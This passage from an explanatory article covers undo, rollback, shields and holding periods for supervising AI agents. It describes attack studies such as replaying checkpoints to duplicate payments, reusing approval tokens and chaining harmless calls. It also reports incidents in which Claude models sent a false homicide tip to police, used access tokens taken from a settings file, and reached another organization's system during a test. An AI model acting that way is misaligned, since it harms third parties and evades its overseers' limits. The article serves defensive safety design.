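Waghmare and Sufi also tested how a gate based on these classes would have handled 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gate requires approval before any action classed as compensable or worse. Once the agent has read any data, the gate also requires approval before calls that could send data to an address outside an approved list. The researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 successful attacks. Their gate would have required approval before all 29 actions, while a gate that distinguishes only between reading and writing would have required it before 18. In 1,209 harmless runs,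 each gate would have required approval about 1.6 times per run.

The advantage came from treating fetching a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can hide data in the address it requests. When the researchers treated web pages as ordinary reading, their gate also caught 18 attacks. The reversibility classes alone therefore caught no more attacks in this test than the distinction between reading and writing. This isn't surprising, because the classes describe how hard a mistake is to repair, and a harmful action can be easy to reverse. The replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

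### When an undo removes the wrong thing

In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved copy erased an edit that a colleague had made after the copy was saved. A program that compared the restored file with the copy would still have reported a perfect recovery.

The researchers also tested two alternatives. One restores the file only if nobody has changed it since the agent's edit. This protects the colleague's work but leaves the agent's mistake for a person to fix. The other is a *three-way merge*, which compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one, and removes only the agent's change. It succeeded with all four test files when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged.

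They found similar problems in Git, a program that stores successive versions of code as a chain of *commits*. In one test, a contributor had added a commit after the agent's, so the usual command for undoing the latest commit removed the contributor's commit from the chain and left the agent's in place. In another test, undoing a commit made during a merge restored the files but lost Git's record that the merge was still under way. The registry had labelled the agent's commit tool as restorable.

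The tests on SQLite, a small database program, are closest to the shop's job. SQLite can cancel a transaction that is still open, but the agent's tool completed each update before reporting back, so a later rollback had nothing to cancel. The researchers could still reverse an update if they had saved the old value. Their reverse command restored that value only if the row still held the agent's value, so it would not overwrite a later change.

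Each of these scenarios used only a few files, which the researchers chose to test particular claims about recovery. The results show ways that undo can fail, but they do not measure how often it fails.

Restoring a backup can also remove other recovery options. According to Railway's documentation, a restore removes any newer backups, although the previous volume remains available. An engineer who mistakenly restores too old a backup therefore still has the replaced data, but loses the backups made after the one restored.

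### Systems with a built-in undo

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and calls rollback the rarest capability. Several systems provide rollback, but most of their published results don't measure it.

STRATUS is a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the agents carry out each repair as a limited transaction, with a checkpoint and a list of the actions taken. A score for the severity of the fault determines whether the repair stands or an undo agent reverses the actions. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS's success rate in repairing faults was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents on two benchmarks. This is evidence that the agents make better repairs, but not that the undo restores every earlier state.

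In STRATUS, a safe state is one no worse than the state before the repair began, so a safe state may still be an outage. Undo can reverse changes to the cloud system, but it can't recover customer requests that failed during a bad repair.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to plans that several language-model agents carry out together. The software prepares compensating actions when it builds the plan and runs separate checks for inconsistencies. In tests on planning problems, Chang and Geng found that language models working alone often broke constraints or failed to recover from disruptions, and that SagaLLM did significantly better. SagaLLM relaxes the strict guarantees of database transactions. For effects outside the system, it depends on every compensating action being available when the agent needs it, but a hotel, for example, may refuse to refund a booking. Kang and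 colleagues also note that a language model writes the recovery logic, so the fallback may be no more reliable than the plan.

POLAR looks for a way to undo an action before allowing it. For each tool, people specify by hand which tools can reverse its effects and how completely. When an agent proposes a change, the software works backwards through these entries to assemble a sequence of inverse actions. Each inverse gets a score between 0 and 1, and the sequence gets the lowest score among its steps. POLAR blocks any proposal that has no complete sequence or scores below 0.8. External effects score zero, so a call with even one of them is blocked.

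Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on the airline tasks. But in retail, the score of the larger model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR's gate often blocked returns and exchanges because they have outside effects, although the customer may well have wanted them.

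The airline gains may not come from the search for an undo. When the team disabled all the inverses that the airline tasks rely on, POLAR blocked nearly every change, yet one model's score still rose by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 with the inverses enabled. Nobody ran the inverse sequences to check whether they worked, and the tests did not measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) uses undo as a remedy for harmful actions that pass all of its several layers of checks. Before the software overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, it saves a complete snapshot that the agent can't alter and a user can restore by command. By default, the software keeps up to 100 snapshots for up to 30 days, so a busy agent could displace a snapshot the user needs within hours.

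Fokou's tests cover 280 attacks and measure how many the checks block, how often the checks stop harmless actions and how long they take, but not whether restoration works. The general design also calls for a snapshot before database writes, but the description of the working software lists snapshots only for files and configurations. Fokou says the system may be unable to reverse sent emails and calls to other companies' services, and recommends human approval for irreversible external actions.

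Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) measured restoration in *Task-State Governance*, using TaskVM, a system they built for agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. TaskVM labels each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible, and before a rollback it shows the user which effects will remain. In tests where the user asked for a rollback, it restored the protected earlier state in 4 of 6 trials. Two comparison agents, which had no restore function, did so in none of their 8 trials. Six trials are too few to estimate a reliable success rate, but the two failures show that this rollback can't be treated as a verified fallback.

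### One payment, sent twice

Software can restore an agent without restoring the world around it. Many programs for building agents save *checkpoints* of the agent's memory, so that it can resume after a crash. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show how this can cause a second payment:

1. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob, and the software saves a checkpoint before the payment.
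2. The agent makes up a reference number and sends the money.
3. A receipt service that Bob controls returns a malformed reply, which crashes the agent.
4. The software restores the checkpoint. The agent's memory now contains no trace of the payment.
5. The agent makes up a new reference number and pays again, so Bob has $1,000.

Reference numbers are meant to prevent duplicate payments. If a bank receives the same number twice, it treats the second request as a repeat. An ordinary program can store the number and send it again, but a language model writes a new request with a different number, so the bank doesn't recognize the repeat. In tests with a simulated bank, an agent made a duplicate payment in all ten runs in which it was restored, and in none of the ten runs without a restoration.

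Restoration can also let an agent reuse an approval. In another example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee restores the agent to a point when it still held the token and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both trials in which the server checked only that the token was genuine, but failed when the server kept its own list of used tokens.

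In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) measured how five widely used agent frameworks resume interrupted work. CrewAI repeated completed actions after a restoration, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph avoided repeats after a planned interruption but not after a crash. Khan also had several processes resume a job that was waiting for one human approval. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the approved action. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in a shared record before acting, and only one claim succeeds.

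Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible effects outside the agent's memory, where a restoration can't erase it. After a restoration, the software compares each new call with the log. If the call has the same purpose as a logged one, the software returns the recorded reply instead of sending a second payment. If the recipient or amount differs, the software blocks the call until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the job. The software also warns the agent if it is about to reuse a spent credential.

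A language model makes this comparison, because reference numbers and times change between attempts while the purpose stays the same. The model can misjudge, for example when a real second payment of $500 to Bob looks much like a repeat. The team tested the attacks but not yet the remedy. For payments planned in advance, ordinary software could create the reference number from the invoice and store it outside the checkpoint, so that the bank's own protection would work again.

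A log can also be wrong about which actions took place. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, describes a payment service that charges a card but whose reply never arrives, so the agent records a timeout. A log of only confirmed payments would omit this charge, while a log written before each payment is sent may include payments that never happened. The software can resolve the uncertainty by logging a reference number before sending each payment and using it to look up the payment after a fault, provided the service supports such lookups.

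*Planarian* (2026) saves versions of the agent's local and remote environment as well as its memory. This prevents mismatches between the agent and the systems it controls, but it cannot recover money that has reached somebody else's account.

The danger is greatest after the shop switches to the new database. If the agent crashes an hour later and the software restores a checkpoint from before the copying began, the agent will start the job again and copy the old database over the one the shop is now using. That erases the data of every customer who registered in the past hour. The supervisor therefore needs its own record that the switch has happened, and the copying tool should block writes to any database in use.

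### The database job with deletion and email last

The classes apply to the shop's job as follows:

| Step | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the databases | No effect | The comparison only reads them |
| Freeze orders | Reversible | The agent can lift the freeze, but the minutes are gone |
| Copy the data | Reversible | The agent can delete the copy while nobody uses it |
| Switch the shop to the copy | Reversible, then compensable | Once customers use the copy, a return requires copying their changes back |
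| Delete the original | Irreversible | An undo period or a complete backup would make it reversible |
| Email the customers | Irreversible | Customers may have read the message |

Some of these labels depend on what the owner is willing to accept. *Revisable by Design* counts a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. But the shop's third rule forbids any false statement to a customer, so a false email breaks the rule on arrival, and a later correction doesn't undo that. Waghmare and Sufi class messages to outsiders as irreversible. They also count actions that affect a service's availability as hard to recover from, which would include the freeze.

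Suppose the owner holds the deletion and the email until the end and keeps the original for a month, as in the design with safe pauses. If the agent's other tools can't delete anything, no single call during that month can destroy the original records. The delay also protects against mistakes by the supervisor. If a bug in the comparison program hides the 400 missing records, deleting the original immediately would destroy them, but while the original exists, engineers can add them to the copy when somebody notices the gap. The delay doesn't help customers if the shop has already told them they have no account.

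The rollback script can stop working before the month ends, even if engineers keep the original. Every new order exists only on the copy until somebody copies it back. If a rollback takes 6 minutes plus 1 minute for every 1,000 changed records, it reaches the 30-minute limit after 24,000 changes. Engineers can avoid this by sending each change to the original as it happens. But then a mistaken deletion on the copy also reaches the original within seconds, so the shop needs a separate snapshot.

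The order of the last two steps also matters. A rollback would make an email about the new server false, so sending the email before the deletion would rule out a rollback while the original still exists. The owner can delete the original before sending the email, or use wording that stays true after a rollback, such as "We carried out maintenance on our customer database this month."

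## Delayed information and delayed harm

Keeping the original database for a month helps only if somebody discovers the missing records within that month. The safety argument depends on the assumptions that the supervisor has up-to-date information about the state, that the fallback acts promptly, and that the look-ahead is long enough to include any harm. A delay can make any of these assumptions false.

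| Delay | Example from the database job | Premise it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The information is old | The supervisor reads record counts from a report that refreshes every five minutes | The supervisor sees the relevant state |
| The fallback is slow | The rollback script has to wait for a locked database | The switch comes before recovery is impossible |
| The harm appears late | The copying tool garbles some addresses, and nobody notices until parcels come back | The supervisor predicts consequences correctly |

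Delayed harm can also invalidate the assumption that a safe fallback exists, because backups and undo periods expire while the shop still seems to be working. Old information and slow fallbacks are easier to handle, because designers can add the delay to the look-ahead if they know its maximum length.

### The car with an old reading

The car is again at distance 8 and speed 3, and its supervisor checks every 0.1 seconds. If the reading is fresh, the look-ahead is 0.2 seconds, twice the time between checks, and the policy may continue.

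Now suppose the reading is half a second old. The car may have been accelerating ever since, so the look-ahead must cover that half second too, for a total of 0.7 seconds. After 0.7 seconds of full acceleration, the car would be moving at speed 3.7 at distance 5.655. Its *v*² of 13.69 would exceed its 2*d* of 11.31, so it could no longer stop, and the supervisor must switch.

In the worst case, even this switch comes too late. The fallback's first command may arrive 0.1 seconds after the check, which is 0.6 seconds after the reading. By then the car could be at speed 3.6 and distance 6.02, and it could not stop in time because *v*² is 12.96 and 2*d* is only 12.04. A supervisor that had used the longer look-ahead from the start would have switched before the car reached this state. At distance 8, that supervisor lets the policy drive at up to about 2.7 units per second, compared with 3.6 when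 readings are fresh.

In general, the look-ahead must cover the age of the reading, twice the time between checks, and any delay between the fallback's first command and its effect. If the brakes also take half a second to respond, the look-ahead grows to 1.2 seconds and the speed limit at distance 8 falls to about 1.9. Checking more often can't make up for an old reading. Even with continuous checks and instant brakes, a half-second delay in the reading limits the car to about 3.1.

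The supervisor can recover some of this loss by recording which commands it has let through. If those commands show that the car held speed 3 during the missing half second, the supervisor can calculate that the car is now at distance 6.5. Another 0.2 seconds of full acceleration would bring it to speed 3.2 at distance 5.88, from which it can still stop, so the policy may continue. This works because the wall doesn't move. If the obstacle were another car, the supervisor would still have to allow for how that car might have moved during the half second.

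Designers also need an upper limit on the delay, because no finite look-ahead is long enough if a reading can be arbitrarily old. If every reading carries a reliable timestamp, the supervisor can measure its age and switch when no recent reading arrives.

A longer look-ahead helps only if the state changes at a limited rate. A record count from five minutes ago can't confirm that a database is still intact, because a single command could have emptied it since. In such cases, engineers can make the tool repeat the check as part of the action. The shop's switching tool could block all changes to both databases, confirm that no record has changed since the comparison, and only then switch.

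### Shields that allow for delay

A shield also needs to allow for delay. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) builds the delay into the game from which software computes the shield.

In the ordinary game, the system observes the current state before it chooses an action. If observations arrive *δ* steps late, it has only the state from *δ* steps ago and the actions it has chosen since. It has not yet observed the environment's moves during those steps, so an action is safe only if the system can still win whatever those moves were. The shield therefore has to keep a queue of the actions whose results it has not yet observed.

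The software solves the game first without a delay, then with a delay of one step, then two, and so on. A state the system can't win from with a short delay is also unwinnable with a longer one, so the software discards it before the next round. This saves work, because a direct translation into an ordinary game grows exponentially with the delay. Even so, in a scenario with a car and pedestrians, the computing time rose from 0.8 seconds without delay to 119 seconds with a delay of three steps.

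The resulting shield keeps the system within the rules as long as the model is right and the delay stays within the assumed limit. The method also gives each state a *controllability* value, the longest delay under which the system can still be kept within the rules from that state. By the earlier calculation, the car at distance 8 and speed 3 can tolerate a delay of about a third of a second when the supervisor checks every 0.1 seconds.

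The team measured the effect of the delay in a grid world where a robot collects treasure and must not collide with a child who chases it. The child moves up to one square per step, so after a three-step delay it may be three squares from its last observed position, and the shield has to keep the robot further away. The figures are averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps each.

| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Interventions |
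|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected 37 percent less treasure, and the shield intervened 34 percent more often.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues also tested the shields in a driving simulator, with a deliberately reckless driver and time steps of half a second. When two cars approached a junction, the shields prevented a collision in every test. As the delay grew, they made the car brake earlier, often for manoeuvres that the other car never made. In the pedestrian tests, the game occasionally reached states in which the shield had no safe action, because the model rounds positions and speeds. No violation followed, probably in part because the model overestimates acceleration and underestimates braking, but the proof doesn't cover those states.

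A later thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), describes both preemptive and post-posed versions of such shields. In the shop, allowing for delay would mean setting an earlier deadline. If the result of the 8-minute comparison takes another 2 minutes to reach the supervisor, the comparison must start by minute 10 instead of minute 12.

### Different states with the same reading

A fresh reading can also leave the state uncertain. A complete copy and one missing 400 records may both produce the message "transfer successful". Researchers model such problems as *partially observable* Markov decision processes, or POMDPs, in which the system receives only incomplete or unreliable observations of the state.

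*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) compares several shields for this setting. A shield that used only the latest observation could do well when that observation identified the state, but did much worse when several states produced similar observations. In one test with adversarial perception errors, the paper's own method failed in 8 percent of runs and got stuck in 78 percent, while a simpler method failed in 12 percent and got stuck in 56 percent. The paper describes this as a clear improvement in safety, but only 14 percent of runs neither failed nor got stuck, compared with 32 percent for the simpler method, and getting stuck does not protect the shop while orders are frozen.

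*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes shields that ensure an agent eventually reaches its goal with probability one. This guarantee does not limit the number of steps, so it would not satisfy a 30-minute rule. The agent may also break its safety rules if the model leaves out a transition that exists in the real system.

### Backups that expire too soon

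Suppose the shop saves a backup every night and keeps the latest seven. One morning a faulty script starts garbling customers' addresses, and nobody notices until day ten. By then all seven backups contain garbled addresses.

On the seventh night, a routine program deleted the last clean backup, making the state unrecoverable more than two days before anyone knew of a problem. A supervisor would have had no reason to stop the program, because deleting the oldest backup is harmless as long as the newer ones are good.

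To prevent this, the shop has to keep backups for longer than it takes to discover the damage and save a clean copy elsewhere. Smaller damage usually takes longer to discover. Suppose each customer has a 1 percent chance of visiting the shop each day, independently of the others, and reports a missing account at once. If 400 records are missing, the chance that somebody reports it on the first day is 98 percent. If one record is missing, the chance that nobody has reported it after a month is 74 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of learning about that one record in time, the shop would have to keep the backup for almost 300 days.

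Relying on customers also breaks the third rule, since they discover the loss when the shop falsely tells them they have no account. A better detector would be a program that checks the copy every night for each of the original customer numbers. It should not share code with the comparison program, or the same bug could hide the same records from both.

Early discovery also makes the repair easier. Engineers have to restore the old addresses from the backup without overwriting any that customers have since changed, and the number of those changes grows with time.

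### Permitted steps that add up

Harm can also be delayed because it builds up over many actions. A rule that depends only on the current call must treat identical calls alike. If one $40 refund is harmless but 500 of them would ruin the shop, such a rule has to allow all of them or block even the first.

The 400 records could go missing a few at a time. Suppose the agent copies the 50,000 records in 100 batches while the shop stays open, and the check after each batch tolerates up to four missing records, assuming that recent changes are still on their way. If every batch lacks four, every batch passes and the copy lacks 400. The supervisor can detect this only if it keeps a running total of missing records or compares the complete databases at the end. The driving monitor that Pandya and colleagues trained only on the next step had a related weakness, since it recognized a collision course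 only when the collision was one step away.

Some harm comes from a combination of different steps, so no single total reveals it. Kekatos and colleagues note that a payment can be dangerous because of where the recipient's details came from, and that a command to a physical device can be dangerous because it follows the previous one too soon. Their logic can express such rules, including a limit on how many times a device may operate within six hours. They also note that the attacks in the STAC collection, made up of individually harmless calls, reportedly succeed more than 90 percent of the time.

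The history must also be trustworthy. In their tests, a single line planted by an attacker defeated a simple check on the origin of data in 94 to 99 percent of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. They therefore count only names that a real lookup returned.

Even with a history, the warning may come late. Of 1,931 successful attacks in AgentDojo, the five general rules flagged 52.4 percent before the final harmful call, 17.7 percent only at that call and 29.9 percent not at all. Early warnings typically came one call ahead, which is enough if the supervisor can hold the agent at that point and waiting is safe, but not if the harm has been building up since the first call.

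### A false police tip

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed several cases in which its Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company did not intend. In one, the company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip claiming that the writer recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

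Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the relevant instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A supervisor that enforced only these instructions could have allowed the tip. Keeping a history would not have helped, because the harm came from a single call that the instructions did not clearly cover.

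Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the police were notified on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they did not know about the incident until then, but found that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded. This protection on the recipient's side prevented the harm. Without it, detectives could have spent more than two months on a false lead before anyone could warn them.

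Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. Some involved a combination of steps. In a case that Bot Mutiny describes, a local government ran an online property map whose settings file contained valid access tokens. Claude Mythos 5 took the tokens from the file and used them to query the map's server directly. Reading a settings file and querying a server are both ordinary actions. To block the query, a supervisor would need a record that the tokens came from the file and that nobody had issued them to the agent.

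An earlier incident took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to another organization's system during a security test. Anthropic had meant the test to run without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the internet. A first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed the model could have had internet access, but it missed this incident. Anthropic found the incident in August, then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

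Finding such actions months later can't undo them, so Anthropic now also tries to detect some of them before they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that runs during tests and checks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. A form submitted during a test that allows internet access might fit neither description. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since built further tools, which blocked all the disclosed cases in the company's tests. Those tests cover known failures, but don't show how the tools would handle the next gap in the instructions. In the meantime, Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is a safe fallback because evaluations can be delayed.

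### Holding periods and staged release

A *holding period* delays the effect of an action so that someone can still cancel it. The shop could hold every email in a queue for 24 hours, much as Railway now waits 48 hours before erasing a deleted volume.

Like an undo period, a holding period must leave enough time to detect the problem and cancel the action. A 24-hour hold on the Philadelphia tip would have expired 71 days before Anthropic found the tip. A hold also helps only if a person or system reviews the action before the hold ends, such as a slower and more careful judge than the one that approved the call.

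Information can also go out of date during a holding period. Suppose that on Monday the supervisor approves an email announcing the move to the new server, and the script rolls the move back that night. The email is false by the time it leaves the queue on Tuesday, so the supervisor has to check it again at release. Delaying some actions, such as reopening orders during a freeze, would itself cause harm.

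*Staged release* applies an action to a few cases first and waits for problems before it continues. It can reveal harm that no inspection of the queue would find. The shop could email 500 of its 50,000 customers and send the rest a day later. If the copy is missing 400 customers at random, the first stage has a 98 percent chance of reaching at least one of them. On average it reaches 4, and the shop can spare the other 396 if somebody reports the problem within the day.

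The four customers have still received a false statement, so the shop has broken its third rule. Staged release can limit how many people an error affects, but it can't enforce a rule that allows no errors. It also misses rare faults. If only four records are missing, the first stage has a 4 percent chance of reaching anyone affected. The first group must resemble the rest, because a shop that starts with its most active customers won't find a fault that affects only dormant accounts.

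### Longer retention and cumulative limits

Keeping backups longer gives people more time to discover damage. The shop could cover a year with, for example, 7 daily, 13 weekly and 12 monthly backups instead of 365 daily ones. But if damage is discovered late, the last clean backup may be up to a month older than the damage, and records created in between may have no clean copy. Retention can also conflict with other rules. For example, the shop would be making a false statement if it told a customer that it had erased their data while a backup still contained them.

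Retaining backups protects only the data they contain, and only if the agent can't delete or overwrite them. It can't recall an email or a police tip. Keeping records of the agent's actions has a different benefit: it lets people find out what happened. Anthropic could find the January incident in August because it still had the transcripts.

A *cumulative limit* stops the agent when a running total becomes too high. In the batch example, a limit of ten missing records would stop the copying after the third batch, when the total reaches 12. The limit applies only to the quantity it counts, so a limit on missing records would not stop the agent from garbling addresses.

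Limits that reset over time also let harm build up before anyone discovers it. A rule that permits three operations of a device in any six hours still permits 84 in a week. The harm possible before discovery is the permitted rate multiplied by the time to discovery. An agent that may send ten emails a day to outsiders could send 720 false ones in the 72 days it took Anthropic to find the police tip. A limit that resets only after someone reviews the earlier emails would cap the number at ten, provided the reviewer recognizes the false ones.
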